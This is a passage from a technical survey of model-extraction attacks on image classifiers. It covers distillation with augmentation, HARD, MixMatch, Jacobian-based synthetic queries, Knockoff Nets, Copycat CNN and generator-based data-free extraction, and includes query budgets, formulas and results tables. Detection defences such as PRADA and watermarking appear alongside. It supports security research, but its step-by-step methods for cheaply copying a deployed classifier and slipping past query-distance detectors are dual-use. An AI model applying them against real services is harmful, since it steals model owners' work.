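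Function matching is difficult for an imitator because it takes so many queries. The teacher has to label a new version of every image in each epoch, so 9,600 epochs on ImageNet take about 12 billion queries, compared with about 1.3 million for the fixed teacher, which labels each image once. On the flower photographs, function matching reached 77.5% accuracy after about a million queries and 96.9% after about a billion, close to the teacher's 97.8%. A student of the same design that started from pretrained weights and learned from the true flower labels reached 97.5% without a teacher.

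Beyer and colleagues report only accuracy, not fidelity. An imitator with a limited query budget could query the classifier on a few distorted versions of each image, store the answers and reuse them in every epoch. This would give fewer distinct views, but all of them would have valid labels.

### Which transformations suit distillation?

*Cross-View Consistency Regularisation for Knowledge Distillation* (2024) notes that only a handful of preliminary studies had examined augmentation in distillation. The most explicit theory is that of Wang and colleagues, who start from the variance of an average of $N$ losses $q(x_i)$:

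$$\mathrm{Var}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}q(x_i)\Big]=\frac1N\mathrm{Var}[q(x)]+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{j<k}\mathrm{Cov}\big[q(x_j),q(x_k)\big]$$

Ten crops of one photograph tend to have similar losses, so their covariance is high and they are less useful than ten unrelated photographs. A good transformation therefore produces images on which the teacher's answers vary more independently. To measure this without using the student, Wang and colleagues average the teacher's scores over groups of 640 images and calculate how much the averages vary between groups. Less variation should mean a better transformation.

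The table shows their results for one teacher and student on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The student trained on the usual images plus one transformed version of each, with fresh labels from the teacher.

| Transformation | Spread of the teacher's average scores (× 10⁻³) | Student's test loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeated image) | 5.47 | 1.098 |
| Mirroring | 5.47 | 1.077 |
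| Cropping and mirroring | 5.41 | 1.084 |
| Cutout (hides a patch) | 5.26 | 1.056 |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of changes) | 5.11 | 1.031 |
| Mixup | 4.99 | 1.049 |
| CutMix | 4.72 | 1.028 |
| CutMix, half chosen by the student's scores | 4.40 | 1.005 |
| CutMix, half chosen by the teacher's scores | 4.15 | 0.975 |

For the last two rows, Wang and colleagues kept the half of the CutMix images on which the student's or teacher's scores were most evenly divided among classes. Choosing by the teacher's scores worked better, but an imitator would need two queries for every image kept. Choosing by the student's scores requires no extra queries and still gave a lower loss than plain CutMix.

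The evidence for the theory has limits. The spread predicted the student's loss well on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced version of ImageNet, but only weakly on the full ImageNet. The relation disappeared in an example where Wang and colleagues used accuracy instead of loss. Their proof also assumes that transformed images come from the same distribution as test images, which is clearly untrue of a photograph with a patch of another pasted onto it.

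Only fidelity shows whether a transformation produces a closer copy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity and accuracy on CIFAR-100, using five 56-layer ResNets together as the teacher and one as the student. Mixup and generated images gave the highest accuracy. The highest fidelity, 86%, came from mixup with a higher temperature, which makes the scores more even across classes. Cropping and mirroring at the same temperature reached 84.5%, only 1.5 points lower. Random noise and unrelated images did worse than the baseline on every measure. Heavier augmentation made the teacher's answers harder for the student to fit.

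Stanton and colleagues also trained control students on the answers of a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from both models being right, so a transformation that improves accuracy will raise fidelity even if the student learns little that is specific to its teacher.

Two papers from 2025 differ on how closely improvement depends on copying the teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the performance gain from distillation on small datasets rose with fidelity, although fidelity never reached 100%. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), the most accurate students learned from a random signal instead of the teacher's scores. The first result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that fidelity caused the gain, and the random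 control in the second suggests that some of the benefit comes from a general reduction in overfitting. The second paper also found that augmenting the teacher's own training made its students copy more of its mistakes. With augmentation, distillation increased agreement on wrong answers by about 12 points over the control, compared with about 0.2 points without it.

### Learning transformations that expose disagreement

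Fixed transformations take no account of what the substitute has already learned. Nix, Burg and Sinz (2023), in *HARD*, trained a third model, the augmentor, to change images so that the student goes wrong but the teacher's answer stays the same. With $g_a$ for the augmentor, $\tilde x=g_a(x)$ for its output and $\mathcal{D}$ for a distance between scores, the two models have the objectives

$$\max_{a}\ \lambda_s\,\mathcal{D}\big[S(\tilde x),T(\tilde x)\big]-\lambda_t\,\mathcal{D}\big[T(\tilde x),T(x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{S}\ \mathcal{D}\big[S(\tilde x),T(\tilde x)\big]$$

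The weights $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_t$ balance the two goals. The first term in the augmentor's objective favours changes that the student has not yet learned to ignore, and the second favours changes for which a copied label would be right. The augmentor trains until the student does badly enough on its images, then the student trains until it does well on them, and the cycle repeats.

A toy example shows the intended benefit. The teacher is the function $\cos(x)$, and the student is a small network trained on inputs from only a few places on the line. Blending inputs with mixup helps the student between those places but not beyond them, while adding random noise helps up to a fixed distance beyond them. When Nix and colleagues let the augmentor adjust the mean and variance of the noise, the training inputs spread further and the student matched the curve further out.

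An experiment on MNIST tested whether a student could learn to recognise shifted digits from a teacher whose design makes it less sensitive to position. The original training digits were all centred.

| Student | Plain distillation, shifted digits | HARD, shifted digits | Teacher, shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 40.3% | 68.9% | 91.3% |
| Vision transformer | 44.7% | 84.1% | 92.8% |

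A much simpler control did better on shifted digits. The same two students, trained with true labels and random shifts, rotations and scalings, reached accuracies of 81.0% and 90.4%. Unlike HARD, though, the control lost several points of accuracy on centred digits.

The benefit also depended on the student in tests on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer that learned from a small ResNet reached 80.9% accuracy with ordinary crops, rotations and mirroring and 87.8% with learned shifts and rotations. An 18-layer ResNet that learned from a larger ResNet reached 93.3% and 93.5% with the same two methods, but only 91.0% with an augmentor based on an image generator. On ImageNet, where the baseline already included mixup and CutMix, the best augmentors added at most 0.9 points on standard test sets. The augmentor that learned shifts and rotations made the students worse on most of the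 unusual test images.

HARD is more difficult for an outside imitator to use than for the teacher's owner. Training the augmentor involves calculating how a small change in the image would change the teacher's scores. This requires either the teacher's parameters or many extra queries to estimate the effect. Every image the augmentor makes also needs a new label.

Popp and colleagues later developed ConfiG, a method for cases where the training images lack some combinations of features. In their tests, the student agreed with the teacher less often, and was less accurate, on ConfiG's generated images than on the baseline method's. Popp and colleagues take this as evidence that the images alter misleading features that the student relies on. Such images are useful queries only if the teacher still classifies them sensibly.

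### Guessed labels and MixMatch

An imitator may have many more natural images than queries. Transforming these images can help the substitute learn from them without any answers from the target. The simplest way is to train the substitute on a task whose answers the imitator already knows. Jagielski and colleagues rotated unlabelled ImageNet photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the substitute to predict the angle as well as to match the target. With about 130,000 queries, this raised agreement on the five highest-ranked classes from 86.4% to 88.2% for a 200-layer ResNet, and from 84.2% to 84.7% for a 50-layer one.

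They got much larger gains on smaller images from MixMatch, a method for training with a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. For imitation, it works as follows:

1. The program makes two randomly transformed versions of each unlabelled image and averages the substitute's scores for them.
2. It sharpens the average by raising each score to a power, typically two, and rescaling. Scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.
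3. Both versions get the sharpened scores as their label. This resembles a copied label, except that it comes from the substitute's own guess.
4. The program blends the queried and unqueried images using mixup and trains the substitute on the results. It then makes new guesses for the next batch with the improved substitute.

Averaging and sharpening push the substitute towards making the same confident prediction for every version of an image. If most images of a class resemble one another, the target's predictions for a few images can then spread to many unqueried ones, but so can wrong predictions.

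Jagielski and colleagues tested MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house-number digits. The targets were 95.8% and 97.4% accurate. The table gives the substitutes' fidelity on the test images.

| Collection | Method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
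| SVHN | Queried images only | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.6% |

On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, MixMatch with 250 queries gave a closer copy than ordinary training with 4,000. Its advantage shrank as the number of queries grew, from 35 points to 7 on CIFAR-10 and from 17 to 3 on SVHN.

These gains depended on unlabelled images as well as augmentation. The imitator held the target's entire training set without its labels, which was 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 73,257 for SVHN. With 250 queries on CIFAR-10, MixMatch could train on 49,750 images that the ordinary substitute did not use, all from the same source as the test images. Isolating the effect of augmentation would require training a substitute on only the 250 queried images and their answers, with the same transformations and mixup. An imitator with only those 250 images would have no unlabelled images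 for MixMatch to use.

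## Queries guided by the substitute's own gradients

*HARD* requires the target's gradients. An imitator who cannot compute them can use the current substitute's gradients instead to calculate how each image should change. Computing these requires no queries, because the imitator has all the substitute's parameters. Papernot and colleagues used them to expand their small sets of handwritten digits, and called the method Jacobian-based dataset augmentation.

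### One round, step by step

The Jacobian of the substitute at an input $x$ is a table of derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which the score $S_c$ for one class rises as one feature $x_i$ increases:

$$J(x)[c,i]=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a digit classifier, the table has 10 rows, one per class, and 784 columns, one per pixel. The method uses only the row for $t(x)$, the label that the target gave, and only the signs in that row. With $X_\rho$ for the set of inputs after $\rho$ rounds and $\lambda$ for the step size, the next set is

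$$X_{\rho+1}=X_\rho\cup\big\{x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(J(x)[t(x)]\big):x\in X_\rho\big\}$$

Each round has five steps:

1. The imitator queries the target on every input that has no label yet.
2. The imitator trains a new substitute from scratch on all the answers so far.
3. For each input, the program computes the row of the Jacobian for the target's label and keeps only the sign of each derivative.
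4. It moves each pixel by $\lambda$ in the direction of its sign, and clips any value that falls outside the valid range. Papernot and colleagues used a step of 0.1 for pixels between 0 and 1.
5. It adds the new images to the old ones, which doubles the set. The next round starts with the target labelling the new images.

Every computed image therefore gets a fresh label. Running $\rho$ rounds from $n$ seeds takes $n\cdot 2^\rho$ queries in total, so ten rounds from 100 seeds take 102,400 queries, 99.9% of them for synthetic images.

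Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the imitator needs more labelled points in directions where the classifier's output changes. They first tried choosing queries with Gaussian noise, but substitutes trained on those queries failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble the inputs the classifier handles. They state that they designed the method to copy the classifier's decision boundaries with few queries, not to maximise accuracy.

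The method relies on the substitute's gradients resembling the target's to some degree. Papernot and colleagues checked this on a target they had trained themselves, by comparing the signs of the two models' loss gradients on 10,000 test digits. Random signs would match at a given pixel about half the time. The two models' signs matched more often near the centre of the image, where the digits are, and matches became more common over the rounds, so the substitute's gradients are least reliable in the first rounds. The comparison with random signs is also lenient, because any two models that recognise digits might respond to similar pixels.

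### A step in two dimensions

Suppose inputs have two features between 0 and 1, and the target answers A whenever $x_1+x_2$ is above 1, and B otherwise. After a first round of training, the substitute's score for A is

$$S_A(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=4x_1-2x_2-1$$

The target labels the seed (0.6, 0.5) as A, and so does the substitute, with a score of 0.60. The derivatives of that score are 0.96 for the first feature and −0.48 for the second, so their signs are +1 and −1. With a step of 0.1, the formula gives the new input (0.7, 0.4), where the substitute's score for A is 0.73. The target also labels this input as A, so the query reveals no error in the substitute.

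Later papers by Juuti and colleagues and by Moshruba and Parsa describe the step in the opposite direction, as one that raises the substitute's loss for the target's label. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log S_A$, so its derivatives always have the opposite signs to those of $S_A$. The new input is then (0.5, 0.6), where the substitute's score for A is 0.45, so its label is B. The target still answers A, because the features add up to 1.1. The two models disagree here, and retraining will push the substitute's boundary past the new point.

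The imitator could not safely have copied the seed's label to (0.5, 0.6). If the target's rule had been "A if $x_1$ is above 0.55", the target would have labelled the seed A and (0.5, 0.6) B. A step towards a boundary is meant to reach points where the label may change, and copied labels are least reliable there.

### Scanned digits and trackpad digits

Papernot and colleagues ran six rounds against the digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, starting once from 150 MNIST test digits and once from their 100 trackpad digits. The table gives each substitute's accuracy on the other 9,850 MNIST test digits. The target's accuracy was about 95%.

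| Round | Queries from MNIST seeds | Accuracy | Queries from trackpad seeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.9% | 100 | 18.7% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.4% | 200 | 19.9% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.4% | 400 | 29.8% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.9% | 800 | 36.9% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.4% | 1,600 | 40.6% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.2% | 3,200 | 57.0% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.2% | 6,400 | 67.0% |

The MNIST seeds come from the same collection as the test digits, while the trackpad seeds share only the ten symbols with them. The accuracy gap between the two substitutes grew from 6 points to 40 by the fourth round, then shrank to 14. The number of queries does not explain the gap, since 1,200 queries from MNIST seeds gave a more accurate substitute than 6,400 from trackpad seeds. However, the MNIST set started with 50 more natural digits, and Papernot and colleagues report a single run for each substitute.

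From the fourth round to the sixth, the MNIST substitute gained less than a point from 7,200 further queries. The trackpad substitute was still gaining ten points a round at the end, so it might have improved further with more queries.

The two substitutes were more alike in how well their adversarial examples fooled the target, which is what Papernot and colleagues wanted them for. The target misread 79% of the adversarial digits computed on the trackpad substitute and 84% of those computed on the MNIST one. A substitute can evidently help find the target's weak points even when it misreads a third of ordinary digits.

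### Reversing the step and sampling the inputs

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, made two changes to the method. The first reverses the step every few rounds. With $\tau$ for the number of rounds between reversals, the step in round $\rho$ is

$$\lambda_\rho=\lambda\cdot(-1)^{\lfloor \rho/\tau\rfloor}$$

They used $\tau=3$, so the steps switch direction every three rounds. After nine rounds on MNIST, starting from 100 test digits, alternating raised a neural network substitute's agreement with a neural network target from 78.0% to 89.3%. This may be because repeated steps in one direction push many pixels to the end of their range, where clipping cancels any further change. Alternating also lets the method try both directions from the two-dimensional example, so the order matters less.

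The second change stops the doubling after three rounds, when the set has 800 images. In each later round, the program picks 400 images at random and computes new versions only of those. It picks them by reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed number of items from a list in one pass, with an equal chance for each. Ten rounds then take $100\cdot 2^3+400\cdot 7=3{,}600$ queries instead of 102,400.

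Papernot and colleagues tested both changes on five kinds of target, with neural network and logistic regression substitutes. A support vector machine (SVM) separates classes with boundaries as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common label among the training examples closest to it. The table shows agreement on the MNIST test digits after nine rounds, when the unsampled versions had made 51,200 queries and the sampled versions 3,200.

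| Substitute and method | Neural network | Logistic regression | SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, original | 78.0% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 62.8% | 81.8% |
| Neural network, alternating | 89.3% | 89.2% | 83.8% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| Neural network, alternating and sampled | 82.9% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 48.6% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression, original | 64.9% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 38.4% | 70.7% |
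| Logistic regression, alternating | 69.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 34.1% | 71.0% |
| Logistic regression, alternating and sampled | 67.9% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 41.9% | 70.9% |

With both changes, the neural network substitute matched a neural network target better than the original method did, using one sixteenth of the queries. Most of the original method's 51,200 queries must therefore have added very little.

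The logistic regression substitute is another sign of this. When the target is also a logistic regression, some setting of the substitute's 7,850 parameters reproduces the target exactly. But after 51,200 answers, more than six per parameter, the two disagreed on 16% of the test digits, even with alternating steps. Either the queries repeated much of the same information or the training did not make full use of them.

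Decision trees were by far the hardest to match, and alternation slightly lowered agreement with them. Papernot and colleagues suggest this is because a tree's output has no useful derivatives. That cannot be the whole reason, because the method only needs the substitute's derivatives, and the neural network matched nearest-neighbour classifiers well even though they have no useful derivatives either. Another possible reason is that a tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold. A step that changes almost all 784 pixels can cross several thresholds at once, and the target's answer doesn't make clear which of them mattered.

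### How much of the shortage was poor training?

Accuracy rose with the number of queries, but so did the amount of training, because Papernot and colleagues trained each substitute for only ten passes through its data. The first trackpad substitute processed 1,000 examples in total, and the last processed 64,000. The rising accuracies may partly reflect this extra training, so they don't by themselves show that 100 or 150 digits are far too few or that synthetic queries supply what is missing.

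In their own tests of different architectures, a network with the target's architecture reached 30.5% accuracy with 600 queries, while a version without the two large layers before the output reached 72.9% with the same queries. After six rounds, the deeper network was ahead, with 82.8% against 78.3%. The 600 answers contained enough information for more than 70% accuracy, but the deeper network had not learned it in a few short passes.

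Juuti and colleagues tested this with the tuned training described earlier. Their search covered 10 to 320 passes and learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01. Papernot and colleagues used the fewest passes and the highest learning rate in that range. The next table shows how much each kind of training gained from the original gradient steps. All figures are macro-averaged F-scores for agreement with the target.

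| Target | Training | Seeds only | After more than 100,000 queries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fixed settings | 40.0% | 95.1% | 55 points |
| MNIST | Tuned | 82.9% | 96.0% | 13 points |
| Traffic signs | Fixed settings | 4.8% | 16.9% | 12 points |
| Traffic signs | Tuned | 32.0% | 39.6% | 8 points |

On MNIST, better training on the original 100 digits provided about three quarters of the improvement that had seemed to come from the synthetic queries. For traffic signs, tuned training on 430 photographs gave a closer copy than about 110,000 queries with the fixed settings. According to Juuti and colleagues, the short training was meant to save time and avoid overfitting. It left the first substitutes underfitted, with more still to learn from the answers they already had.

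Even after tuning, the substitutes lacked data and fell well short of their targets, especially on traffic signs. Synthetic queries helped, but natural images helped more per query. On MNIST, agreement rose to 93% with 500 natural digits instead of 100, while it reached 96% after 102,300 synthetic queries (last MNIST row in the table). For traffic signs, 2,150 natural photographs gave 47%, compared with 39.6% in the table. These comparisons use different query budgets, whereas Oliynyk and colleagues later held the budget equal.

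### Overlapping queries

Part of the waste comes from repeated steps landing on the same points. In the two-dimensional example, suppose retraining leaves the signs unchanged. The next round moves the seed (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.6) again, and moves the copy already at (0.5, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.7). After $k$ rounds, the $2^k$ inputs from one seed occupy at most $k+1$ different points on a line. Six rounds, for example, give 64 inputs at no more than seven points.

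The overlap gets worse when a step crosses the target's boundary and the label changes. With two classes, the next step raises the loss for the new label and returns to the previous point. Points overlap less with real networks, because the signs differ from image to image and change with retraining. But Juuti and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network with two features and three classes, where the original steps produced no new points after the first. They suspect that overlap also explains why agreement on random inputs stopped rising after the sixth round on MNIST.

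Their remedy was to pick a random class other than the target's label for each new query, then change the input to lower the substitute's loss for that class. A digit labelled 4 might move towards 9 in one version and towards 7 or 1 in others, so the queries from one seed spread in several directions. They also replaced the single step with several smaller ones and recalculated the signs after each. Features whose signs change along the way then move less, which makes exact repeats rarer.

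As a control, they made queries without gradients by randomly changing the brightness or colour of the whole image. Moshruba and Parsa repeated most of these tests in 2026 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. The table gives agreement on test images after about 100,000 queries, starting from ten seeds per class.

| How each new query was made | MNIST, Juuti and colleagues | Traffic signs, Juuti and colleagues | MNIST, Moshruba and Parsa | Clothing, Moshruba and Parsa | CIFAR-10, Moshruba and Parsa |
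|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step (original) | 96.0% | 39.6% | 96.1% | 77.5% | 24.4% |
| Several smaller steps | 95.9% | 45.2% | 87.0% | 78.7% | 22.6% |
| One step towards a random class | 96.8% | 26.1% | – | – | – |
| Smaller steps towards a random class | 96.7% | 50.8% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 24.9% |
| Random brightness or colour | 88.9% | 63.9% | 83.4% | 72.8% | 30.7% |

Smaller steps towards random classes did better than the original step on all three sets of greyscale or traffic sign images, by between 1 and 11 points, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Choosing a random class was not enough by itself, since a single step towards one lowered agreement on traffic signs to 26.1%, below the 32.0% the tuned substitute had reached before any synthetic queries. Juuti and colleagues do not explain this result.

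Moshruba and Parsa also used different step lengths for different methods. The smaller steps added up to at most 0.03 per pixel in the second row and 0.25 in the fourth, compared with 0.1 for the original method, so their results don't separate the effect of direction from the effect of distance. Juuti and colleagues found that longer steps raised agreement on MNIST but lowered it on traffic signs, so no single length suits both.

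### Why colour changes helped on traffic signs

Random colour changes gave the lowest agreement on both MNIST tests and the highest on traffic signs. Juuti and colleagues found that agreement was 7.1 points lower than with the original gradient step on MNIST and 24.3 points higher on traffic signs.

MNIST digits are pale strokes on a nearly black background, so their brightness varies little. Making a 4 brighter or darker doesn't change its shape, so querying it reveals nothing about how the target separates 4s from 9s. The test set also contains few digits that look like the altered ones. A greyscale image can only become lighter or darker by the chosen step, so the program's four versions of each digit included at most two different images. Even so, the colour changes gave 88.9%, which is above the 82.9% from the seeds without synthetic queries, though below the result of a better use of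 the same query budget.

Photographs of traffic signs vary greatly in lighting. Juuti and colleagues suggest that their few hundred seed photographs differed in contrast from the target's training images, and that random colour changes helped compensate. If so, the changes brought the query distribution closer to the deployment distribution, which more gradient steps around badly lit seeds would not do. A colour photograph also has three channels that can each be raised or lowered, so each step can produce eight versions instead of two.

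Juuti and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by, for example, matching the contrast of the seeds to that of the test images. Moshruba and Parsa's results are consistent with it. Colour changes did worse than the original step on both greyscale datasets, by 13 and 5 points, but did 6 points better on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

The ranking of these traffic sign substitutes reverses on altered images. Juuti and colleagues used each substitute to compute alterations intended to produce a particular wrong answer. Of the alterations from the gradient-trained substitute, 59% worked on the target, compared with about 10% from the colour-trained one. Each substitute was the better copy on inputs like those it had learned from, since gradient steps produce queries that resemble adversarial examples and colour changes produce ones that resemble photographs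 in different light.

### Where the method runs out

Moshruba and Parsa recorded agreement on MNIST after every round. The first 700 synthetic queries raised it by about 17 points, to 90%, and the next 101,600 added only about 6 points.

On CIFAR-10, even the full budget gave a poor copy. A hundred photographs, ten per class, show very little of the variety of cats, ships and lorries in the test set. The program can make a thousand versions of each photograph, but none of them shows another cat or a ship from another angle. The extra queries therefore mostly reduce the sampling gap around those 100 photographs and leave the shift gap in place, because most of the deployment distribution remains unexplored. MNIST digits vary much less, which probably explains why the method does so well there.

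Late rounds can make the substitute worse if the target's labels are unreliable on unnatural inputs. Moshruba and Parsa also copied a spiking neural network, which turned each image into random pulses and so could label the same image differently each time. Its labels were 99.7% consistent on MNIST test digits but only 64% consistent on random images. Under the original method, the substitute's agreement with the target on test digits peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries and then fell to 85.9%. Agreement fell in two of the three runs. When the imitator queried each image five times and kept the most common label, agreement no longer fell in the late rounds, which suggests that noisy labels on increasingly unnatural images had caused the decline.

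### Queries that look unnatural

The signed step changes almost every pixel by the same amount, including those in the empty background, so a digit soon acquires a speckled pattern that no pen would leave. The queries from one customer also show an unusual regularity. For an image with $d$ pixels, every new query lies at the same distance from the image it came from, apart from the effect of clipping:

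$$\|x'-x\|_2=\lambda\sqrt{d}$$

For MNIST and a step of 0.1, this is 2.8. Distances between unrelated natural images are spread over a range.

*PRADA*, the detector that Juuti and colleagues built, uses this difference. It measures each query's distance from the customer's earlier ones and raises an alarm if the distribution of these distances is too far from a bell curve. In their tests, it flagged the original method soon after the imitator moved from natural seeds to synthetic queries. The right threshold depends on the service, because honest customers can also send similar images. For example, a car approaching a road sign takes a series of nearly identical photographs, which caused false alarms when the threshold was strict.

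This kind of detection does not work against every imitator. Mei, Zhang and colleagues found in *D-ADD* (2025) that distances between queries hardly distinguished ordinary customers from an imitator who sent natural images from a different collection. They also write that copies made with adversarial steps are much less accurate than other copies, because the steps are designed to trace the boundary. This claim fits the results on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, but not those on MNIST.

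### A standard benchmark

Researchers still use the method ten years after its publication, mostly to test defences. The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* calls it seminal and notes that it remains feasible when a service returns only labels. Moshruba and Parsa used it as one of four attacks to test whether spiking networks are harder to copy. *ComMark* (2025) and *DeepTracer* (2025) use it to test watermarks, which are unusual responses that an owner trains into a model to recognise copies later. The owner wants any substitute that learns from the model's answers to inherit the watermark. Both papers also try versions of the method in which the target returns only labels.

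Such tests need an undefended target for comparison, because a defence that does nothing can seem to work if the attack would have failed anyway. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Moshruba and Parsa copied had no defence, yet the original method produced a substitute that agreed with it on fewer than a quarter of the test images.

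## Querying with unrelated or generated inputs

Most of the methods so far start from at least a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit. An imitator who wants to copy a retinal scan classifier but has no retinal scans can query it with photographs of other things, or with images from a program trained to generate them. Both approaches put the query distribution far from the deployment distribution, where the bounds for shifted queries guarantee very little. Even so, some of the substitutes trained this way are nearly as accurate as their targets.

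### Millions of unrelated photographs

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) sent 3.4 million photographs from two public collections, mostly ImageNet, to three classifiers that returned only labels. One target recognised facial expressions, one recognised objects, and one detected pedestrian crossings in satellite images. For each target, the researchers trained one substitute on the photographs and the labels it returned, a second on a smaller set of images from the target's own domain, and a third on both sets, one after the other. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes.

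| Task | Target | Unrelated photographs | Images from the domain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (7 classes) | 88.7% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| Objects (9 classes) | 95.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| Crossings (2 classes) | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% |

For facial expressions, the unrelated photographs worked about as well as images of faces, but it took 52 times as many. The face set had 65,660 images, which is what 980 photographs and 66 altered versions of each would give. At Microsoft's price for a similar service, labelling the faces cost about $7 and labelling the unrelated photographs cost $342.

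"Unrelated" is a slight overstatement. The nine object classes are animals and vehicles, and ImageNet contains many images of both. All the substitutes also started from pretrained weights, and the one for facial expressions started from a network already trained to recognise faces.

Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied Microsoft's emotion service. The service was right on 35.1% of their test images and the copy on 34.1%, which they report as 97.3% of the service's performance. Two models with accuracies this low could disagree on every image, so this result is almost no evidence of fidelity.

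### Sixty thousand photographs

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) used far fewer queries, but its targets returned all their scores. Targets and substitutes were ResNet-34 networks that started from ImageNet weights. The table gives the accuracy of substitutes trained on 60,000 randomly chosen photographs from ImageNet or from OpenImages, a collection from Flickr. For comparison, it also gives the accuracy of substitutes trained on the target's answers to its own training images.

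| Target | Target's accuracy | Its own training images | ImageNet | OpenImages | Target's classes found in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 73.6% | 42% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 1% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 15% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 47.0% | 0% |

Almost none of the 200 bird species are ImageNet classes, yet a substitute trained with ImageNet photographs was only 2.3 points less accurate than one trained with the target's own training photographs. Part of the reason is that the bird classifier had only about 6,000 training photographs, a tenth as many as the imitator sent. The eye disease classifier was the hardest to copy, but its substitute still reached 47.7% accuracy, well above the 20% expected from guessing.

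Pretraining probably explains much of this success. Atli and colleagues re-tested the method in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019). According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), they found that it works across different architectures as long as both the target and the substitute start from pretrained models.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing the photographs adaptively. A program learned which categories of image to draw from, and earned a reward when the target was confident, when the answers covered varied classes, and when the substitute was wrong. With ImageNet photographs, this added 1 to 3 points for the first three targets but subtracted 3 for eye disease. The eye disease target was confident about every image, so the program had nothing to learn from. In a test where the pool included the target's own training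 images, rewarding uncertain answers, as active learning often does, worked less well than rewarding confident ones, because uncertain answers mostly came from irrelevant photographs.

*Knockoff Nets* is still a standard method. Baltz and colleagues used it in 2026, but they queried each target with a reserved fifth of the target's own dataset, so their results don't show how well the method works with unrelated inputs.

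### Why a broad collection can work

A photograph of a teapot can help a substitute recognise sparrows because the target's layers respond to colours, textures and shapes rather than to whole sparrows, and its last layer adds up these responses into a score for each class. Suppose the substitute and target share every layer except the last, which in a ResNet-34 has 512 weights and a bias for each class. Exact scores for 513 photographs would then be enough to work out how the target scores any image, whatever the photographs show, as long as the 512 features fed into the last layer vary independently across them.

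Real substitutes need many more queries than in the example, because they do not share the target's layers exactly and the target's scores are rounded. The queries must still include the features the substitute needs to learn. If no queried image contains feathers, the target's answers do not determine the substitute's weights on feather-like features, just as the loan records did not distinguish income from home ownership.

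A larger query set helps because useful features are rare in a broad collection. If one photograph in 1,000 contains a pattern that separates two species of sparrow, 60,000 queries supply about 60 examples and 3.4 million supply about 3,400. If the classifier returns only labels, the imitator needs even more examples. Atli and colleagues reached only 53.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 unrelated photographs, while Correia-Silva and colleagues reached 94.0% on nine of the ten classes with 34 times as many. The two experiments also used different networks and pretraining, so size explains only part of the difference.

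A large collection of images also fails if it lacks variety. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier and an SVHN house-number classifier using at most 50,000 distinct images from each source. The table gives the substitutes' accuracy.

| Queried images | CIFAR-10 target (95.5%) | SVHN target (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
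| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | – |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

Querying with photographs of animals and vehicles was enough to copy a classifier of house numbers, but the reverse worked poorly. Truong and colleagues suggest that reading digits is a simpler task, whose features a network can learn even from noise. On CIFAR-10, the dataset of animals and vehicles, a substitute trained on noise did no better than guessing.

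### A generator that looks for disagreement

An imitator with no suitable collection can train a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. Truong and colleagues and, at about the same time, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, in *MAZE*, trained the generator against the substitute. With $T$ for the target's outputs, $S$ for the substitute's and $\mathcal{L}$ for a measure of how much they differ, the objective is

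$$\min_{S}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(T(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

The generator changes its parameters to increase the disagreement, and the substitute then trains on the new images to remove it. If this works, the queries keep shifting to inputs that the substitute still gets wrong. The augmentor in *HARD* has a similar role, but it alters natural images instead of starting from random numbers.

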